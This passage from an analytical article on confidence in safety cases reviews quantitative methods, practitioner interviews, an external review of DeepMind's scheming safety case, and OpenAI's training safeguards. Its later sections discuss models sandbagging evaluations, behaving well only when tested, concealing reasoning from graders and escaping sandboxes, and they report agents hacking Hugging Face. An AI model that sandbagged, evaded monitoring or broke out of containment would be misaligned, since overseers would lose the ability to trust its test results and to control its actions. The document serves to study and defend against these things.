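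The most important failure for an overall confidence argument is in their version of the example by Ayoub and colleagues, which they expand to 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the developers have eliminated 20 of them, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. The evidence for the last hazard is the fault tree and test results described above. The method averages the hazards with equal weights.

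| Situation | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One proof is invalid | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history contradicts the claim about the last hazard | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

In the second row, an engineer entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so the proof does not show what it should. The proof's sufficiency drops from 0.8 to 0.05, but the average divides that loss by 21, so the total falls by less than 0.04. The method would accept the argument in all three situations. This is false compensation, because the evidence about the other hazards fails the condition of relevance, as the pump's insulation tests did. Six of the twelve techniques let good evidence mask a gap or counter-evidence in this way.

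Graydon and Holloway also combine 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence. They report that this reduces sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.079 and makes the argument unacceptable. They seem to have divided by 21 again, although only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives a sufficiency of about 0.56 and an uncertainty of about 0.07, so the argument would probably still be acceptable. This correction weakens their claim that regrouping reverses the decision. But sufficiency still changes substantially for no good reason, and an argument can now be accepted with a worthless proof for one hazard out of three.

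Other techniques fail differently. In one based on Bayesian networks, reducing confidence that the hazard list is complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers confidence in the system's safety only from about 90% to 86%. Another technique scores a hazard log with questions about whether the person who checked it was independent and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get top marks, because a record of their incompetence counts as information on staff competence.

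There was little evidence that the techniques worked. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed small arguments, and the technique's results typically differed from theirs by about one step on a verbal scale. But the researchers used the students' answers both to set up the technique and to judge it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Nobody checked these opinions against actual results.

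Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody could justify relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy, though they do not claim that the mathematics is wrong. Few of the papers explained how to turn a result into a decision, so a reader who calculated 80% confidence would not know whether that was enough.

### Choosing the rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 with a method that uses different rules for different kinds of argument. They treat confidence as the share of possible concerns that the evidence has removed. The calculation should reflect whether two lines of evidence remove many of the same concerns or each deal with a different part of the problem. The table applies their rules to three premises with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%.

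| Relationship between the premises | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, with unknown dependence | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidence levels | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply conditional levels of 90%, 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Equal, separate parts of the problem | Average | 85% |
| Separate parts with 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 86.5% |
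| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent ways to remove the same concerns | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Doubt in the conclusion ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on how the relationship between the lines is described, so that description is one of the most important assertions in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby handle it with a side-claim, for example that the lines are diverse enough, and multiply the result by confidence in that side-claim. If the developers are only 90% sure of the side-claim, confidence in the conclusion falls from 99.7% to about 89.7%, slightly less than the strongest line gives alone.

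They keep the original multiplication for the AI example with the seven-day shutdown. An updated safety case matters only after someone detects the attack, and the shutdown follows both, so the three confidence levels already describe successive steps. The 22% is therefore correct if those three levels are correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The example of 21 hazards is a good test. Hazards are separate parts of the problem, so their rule is an average, and equal weights match the original example. If the sufficiency figures serve as confidence levels, the two items of evidence for the last hazard together give 85%:

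```
all evidence good:   (20 × 0.80 + 0.85) / 21          ≈ 0.802
one invalid proof:   (19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.85) / 21   ≈ 0.767
```

The arithmetic therefore hides the invalid proof just as the older method did. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak premise among many. They answer that the earlier check for soundness would surely reject a premise with 5% confidence, so nobody should reach the calculation in this situation.

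That is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but the protection comes entirely from the reviewers' judgement and is weaker in less extreme cases. Suppose 20 hazards have 95% confidence and the last has 70%, which a reviewer might accept as true with some reservations. The average is about 93.8%, although the developers cannot be more than 70% sure that they have dealt with every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning probabilities helps to reveal such weak premises, but someone has to read the individual figures, because the 70% barely lowers the average.

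If the weights show how much of the risk comes from each hazard, the average estimates the share of the risk that the developers have dealt with. It does not measure confidence that they have adequately mitigated every hazard, because that claim is false if even one is not. Either figure could be useful, but a regulator who needs confidence in the claim about every hazard should not accept 93.8% as the answer.

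Their method does better on the hazard list, where the arithmetic itself removes the counterexample. They treat the list's completeness as a side-claim and multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in that claim. If confidence in the rest is 90%, the result is 89.9% when the developers are 99.9% sure the list is complete, and 0.09% when they are 0.1% sure. (Bloomfield and Rushby give 0.009% because they misquote the original 0.1% as 0.01%.)

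Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about the effect of dividing premises differently. Two premises with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developers replace the stronger one with ten smaller premises at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and expect confidence in the smaller premises to change. A simpler solution is to weight premises by risk. If the ten smaller premises together still represent half of the risk, the average stays at 72.5%.

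### Comparing versions of an argument

The calculations are more useful for comparing two versions of an argument than for judging one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a Bayesian network connects a specification, the software, its test oracle and the test results. Initially, incorrect software has about a 33% chance of passing its tests. If the developers start testing only when they have high confidence that the specification is testable, that chance falls to about 13%. The comparison draws attention to the oracle, which was assumed to be correct in the original argument.

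The inputs printed in their report give about 14% and 8%. The first published figure is more than twice as high as it should be, but the conclusion that a testable specification helps still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they invented the inputs and that the relationships matter more than the values. An error of this size would be much more serious if a regulator had set a limit of 20%.

Comparisons can also mislead if the rule makes one version look better for a reason unrelated to safety. For example, a developer who divides a strong premise into ten and uses equal weights raises the calculated confidence without adding any evidence. It is therefore worth repeating a comparison with another plausible rule before trusting it. For the 21 hazards, the average barely changes when confidence for one of them drops from 95% to 70%, but multiplication reduces the total from about 34% to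 25%. Neither total is a good measure of safety, but a relative fall of about a quarter is easy to notice. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the older rules for this purpose, to signal that something may need investigation.

Anyone deciding whether to release a system also needs to combine the confidence figure with the consequences of being wrong, as in the expected-failure formula. This cannot correct an inaccurate confidence figure, and nobody has yet shown that any of these methods produces accurate ones. The newer work on subjective logic and Assurance 2.0 supports its calculations with worked examples, much as the older papers did.

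Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test a method. People who apply it to the same argument should get similar results, as should people who apply it to different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems given higher confidence should also have fewer accidents. This last test is the most convincing but the hardest, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. The first test needs only two teams and one safety case. Passing it would not prove much, since a method that always reports "medium" confidence would pass. But if two teams got 60% and 95% from the same case, they would know not to rely on either figure.

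## How practitioners and reviewers judge confidence in real safety cases

Hawkins and colleagues had only preliminary experience of using separate confidence arguments when they proposed them in 2011. They reported a smaller core safety argument as one benefit, but this is almost guaranteed when material is moved out of it. The whole safety case can still grow, as it did with the 51 extra claims for the pump extract.

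A fair trial would measure whether a separate confidence argument helps reviewers find more problems. Researchers could plant the same weaknesses in two versions of a safety case, one with the confidence argument and one without, and give each version to a different group of reviewers. They could then compare how many weaknesses each group found and how long each group took. To test the overall confidence argument, they would need to plant at least one weakness that two lines of argument share.

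### What 19 practitioners use

Interviews with working engineers give less direct evidence, but they show what people do on real projects. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. To their knowledge, this was the first empirical study of how practitioners use methods for assessing confidence.

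The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. Participants had an average of 16 years of experience in systems assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases for cars, six for defence and four for railways, and many had worked in several industries. Thirteen were from North America and four from the UK. Two analysts read the transcripts separately and labelled each passage with the topics it covered. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels at first and 97% after discussing their differences. A method counted for a participant only if both analysts had applied its label.

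| Way of gaining confidence | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Checking each step of the reasoning | 5 |
| Considering who worked on the case | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments, such as those at claim points | 3 |
| Ratios, such as defeaters to claims | 3 |
| Bayesian networks | 2 or fewer |
| Belief functions | 2 or fewer |

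Only three participants described separate confidence arguments, although 15 had used GSN or something like it, so unfamiliar diagrams are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The number could be higher than three, because the interviewer asked an open question about methods rather than reading out a list. Claim points had also been in the GSN standard for only about three years. The published counts do not show whether any of the three had combined their confidence arguments into an overall one.

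All the participants relied on review, though one thought that people trusted it too much. Five described a stricter form, in which a reviewer checks whether the premises of each step in the argument support its conclusion. This would catch a bad inference, but it might not reveal that two distant steps depend on the same doubtful document, since each step can look sound when read alone. An experienced reviewer might notice the shared document anyway, but the next reviewer would have no record that anyone had looked for it.

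The study's most concrete result comes from a participant whose organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time the organisation searched for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, it found about 25 problems it had missed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and any fresh look at the case might have found some of the same problems. Still, it suggests that an organisation can produce safety cases for years without seriously challenging them.

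Participants who used defeaters did not know when to stop looking for them. They also disagreed about whether to leave a defeater in the argument after resolving it. Some thought that keeping it showed useful work, while others worried that readers who did not know the technique would criticise the case unfairly. A separate confidence argument could help with this disagreement, because developers could keep resolved defeaters there without cluttering the safety argument. It would not help them decide when to stop looking, since Hawkins and colleagues have no stopping rule for assurance deficits either.

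### Why most of them avoid numbers

The interviewer asked everyone directly about quantitative methods, so these answers are more complete than the counts in the table. Thirteen participants knew of such methods but had never used one on a real system, and two had done so. Thirteen had a negative opinion of the methods.

At least twelve of those thirteen had never used a quantitative method on a real project, and neither of the two users gave a clearly negative answer. The low opinion therefore comes mostly from expectations. Those expectations are reasonable, given how many published methods failed when Graydon and Holloway tried them. One of the two users was positive, and found it easier to show experts a provisional probability and ask them to react than to ask for one without a starting point. The risk is that the experts will stay too close to the first number they see.

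Participants gave Diemert and colleagues several reasons for their distrust:

- A number with no basis may be worse than no number, because managers and regulators are used to trusting numbers from engineers.
- An engineer who tells a regulator that he is 86% confident in a system will then have to prove the 86%.
- Engineers may understand a process very well and still be unable to turn that understanding into a reliable figure.
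- It is unclear whether a result of 0.82 is good enough to deploy a system, or whether raising it to 0.87 would change anything.

Quantifying confidence also takes considerable work. One recent method based on belief functions needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A case with 500 elements therefore needs at least 1,500 numbers.

An overall confidence argument can avoid most of these objections because it does not need numbers. But it still faces the two barriers that participants mentioned most often, extra work (13 people) and inadequate guidance (12 people). The 2011 proposal gives developers a template for each claim point, but they have to invent their own procedure for finding shared deficits.

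Seventeen participants said assessing confidence had helped their projects, though three had also seen it harm particular projects. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with people such as decision-makers, but only six to help decide whether to deploy a system. Sixteen thought assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended. These answers cover every method, including ordinary peer review, so they are not evidence for confidence arguments in particular. People who have built careers in assurance are also likely to think it is useful. Diemert and colleagues say their sample cannot support statistical conclusions about practitioners in general.

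### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case

In its safety case about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running, to cause severe harm by scheming. The company then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because the model did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven tests of situational awareness.

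*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people reviewed this argument in about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which some of them had to learn first. Each person then read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, to avoid adopting a colleague's opinion. Next, the team examined what the case covered, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm and weighed the evidence. Two members each checked the logic of one branch, listed the defeaters they found and criticised the other's work. The team also wrote counter-cases, which argue that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

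The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them in its own paper but had not explained why the remaining risks were acceptable. The table shows which of the main findings a check of the whole argument would address.

| Finding | Would a whole-argument check address it? |
|---|---|
| The top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming | No. The developers have to narrow the claim or extend the safety argument |
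| "Severe harm" has no precise definition | No. The definition needs its own justification |
| The argument treats the lack of either ability as enough | Yes. It raises the question of whether one branch can make up for the other |
| Many inferences and items of evidence have no justification | Partly. A full list of assertions would expose the gaps, but somebody has to fill each one |
| Defeaters remain unresolved | Partly. Evidence elsewhere might make some of them acceptable |
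| Several tests measure nearly the same ability | Yes. They share a weakness |

DeepMind could not have combined the individual confidence arguments into an overall one, because most of them were missing. It would first have had to fix the claim and justify each step. But two of the findings concern how the branches relate to each other, and nobody could have found them by examining one branch at a time.

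One of these is what the reviewers call the disjunctive argument. DeepMind treats the lack of either ability, stealth or situational awareness, as sufficient, so strong evidence that the model lacks situational awareness could compensate for weak evidence about stealth. The reviewers object that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm, for example if the people running it gave it information it could not have worked out for itself. If they are right, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities, and strong evidence about one cannot compensate for weak evidence about the other.

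Confidence depends heavily on whether the safety case has to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, or at least one of them. Suppose DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. With the same test results, it would be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one, but only 64% sure that it lacks both.

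The two branches could also fail together. A model might do badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this would invalidate the results for both abilities. DeepMind acknowledges the possibility, and the reviewers list it under each branch and note that the underlying problem is the same. In a table of deficits against lines of argument, sandbagging would have a mark in both columns. Better software around the model would also have a mark in both, since it could let the model do things in use that it could not do in the tests.

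The reviewers also call both sets of tests too narrow, but this is not necessarily a shared deficit. Each set could be narrow in a different way, in which case widening one would not fix the other. When two deficits have the same description, developers need to ask whether a single fact accounts for both.

The reviewers concluded that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measure the same basic ability, which leaves about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with situational awareness would still fail each distinct test half the time. It would fail all eleven tests about once in 2,000 attempts if they were independent, but it would fail all of three independent tests about once in eight. The reviewers also found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were slight evidence against it.

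Overall, they judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how the model behaves on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claims that matter, about what the model could do in real use. They did not publish probabilities, because the inputs would be highly subjective and the items of evidence overlap. The two people who weighed the evidence thought the exercise made them look at it from different angles, but did not find the results directly useful.

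The reviewers did not assess overall confidence in DeepMind's case. They consider such an assessment most valuable once an argument is sound and the developers have dealt with its defeaters, and this case had not reached that point. Waiting makes sense for a calculation like the one in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, because a total for an unsound argument means very little. But reviewers can check for shared weaknesses earlier. In this review, possible sandbagging and overlapping tests were among the reasons to doubt the argument itself.

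### How much the review establishes

The review shows that a small team of outsiders can find serious gaps in a published AI safety case, but it is less clear that they needed a structured method to do it. The team reported that many of the problems were already evident when they pooled their notes from the first, unstructured reading, and that more experienced members found problems more easily. No second team reviewed the same case in a different way, so there is nothing to compare the results with.

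Some of the criticism also depends on what DeepMind intended the case for. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it as research. A missing hazard log would be alarming if the case had supported a deployment decision, but unsurprising if it was published as research. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing documents may exist inside the company.

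DeepMind's argument assumes that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers refute this with one of their two main counterexamples, a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The other, a faulty software deployment in 2012, cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm.

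The reviewers also argue that tests of a model cannot justify deployment without evidence about how the company develops and controls the model. ONR similarly requires both production excellence and an independent examination of the product.

The team's recommendations go beyond what it tested. It wants developers to identify the weakest parts of their own argument, and to explain what evidence would overturn the conclusion and what changes would invalidate it. Ideally, reviewers would form their own opinion of the weakest parts before reading the developer's. These recommendations seem sensible, and a developer who followed them would have much of the material for an overall confidence argument. But DeepMind had not provided such a self-assessment, so the team could not find out how much it would help.

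### OpenAI's plans for training

OpenAI has also started working towards safety cases. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models receive rewards for completing tasks well. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but do not apply to deployment. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. A safety case could therefore cite the guidelines as recommended practices, but they do not yet form an argument that training is safe.

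Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had explained in August how the three areas fit together: alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security limits what a model can reach, and monitoring lets staff detect and respond to bad behaviour.

A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is more specific about how one protection can offset a weakness in another. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxing, which means running the model in an isolated environment. This form of compensation meets the condition of relevance, because a good sandbox limits harm whether or not the model is aligned. But the sandbox also has to contain a capable model that is trying to escape. OpenAI says the July 2026 incident, in which its agents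 hacked the AI company Hugging Face, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Monitoring can make up for a weak sandbox only if somebody acts in time. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being found. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An hour may be fast enough to stop slow sabotage of a research project but too slow to stop an attack over a network. The September guidelines propose a system that can pause a training run automatically, which would partly solve this problem.

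OpenAI also says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is close to the judgement that Hawkins and colleagues assign to the overall confidence argument. But the statement is too general for an outsider to work out how much monitoring would make up for a given doubt about alignment.

Two of the measures in the September guidelines would help with weaknesses that cross from one area to another. The first is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training. If graders could mark a model down for its reasoning, it might learn to conceal its intentions, and training meant to improve alignment would then damage monitoring. The second is to track whether models recognise when they are being tested. A model that can tell might behave well only during tests, which would make it look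 better aligned than it is. It might also make a poor attempt at escaping when OpenAI uses it to test a sandbox, which would make the sandbox look stronger than it is.

A table of deficits with a column for each of the three areas would make other shared weaknesses easier to find. One row should be dependence on AI models. OpenAI already has automated investigators examine the activity that its monitors flag, and Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If those models had the same flaw as the model in training, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them similarly, all three protections could fail together. DeepMind's reviewers similarly note that oversight is no longer independent if AI systems help write the monitors and evaluation software. Adding more alignment techniques might not help much, since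 Dung and Mai found that several of them could fail under the same conditions.
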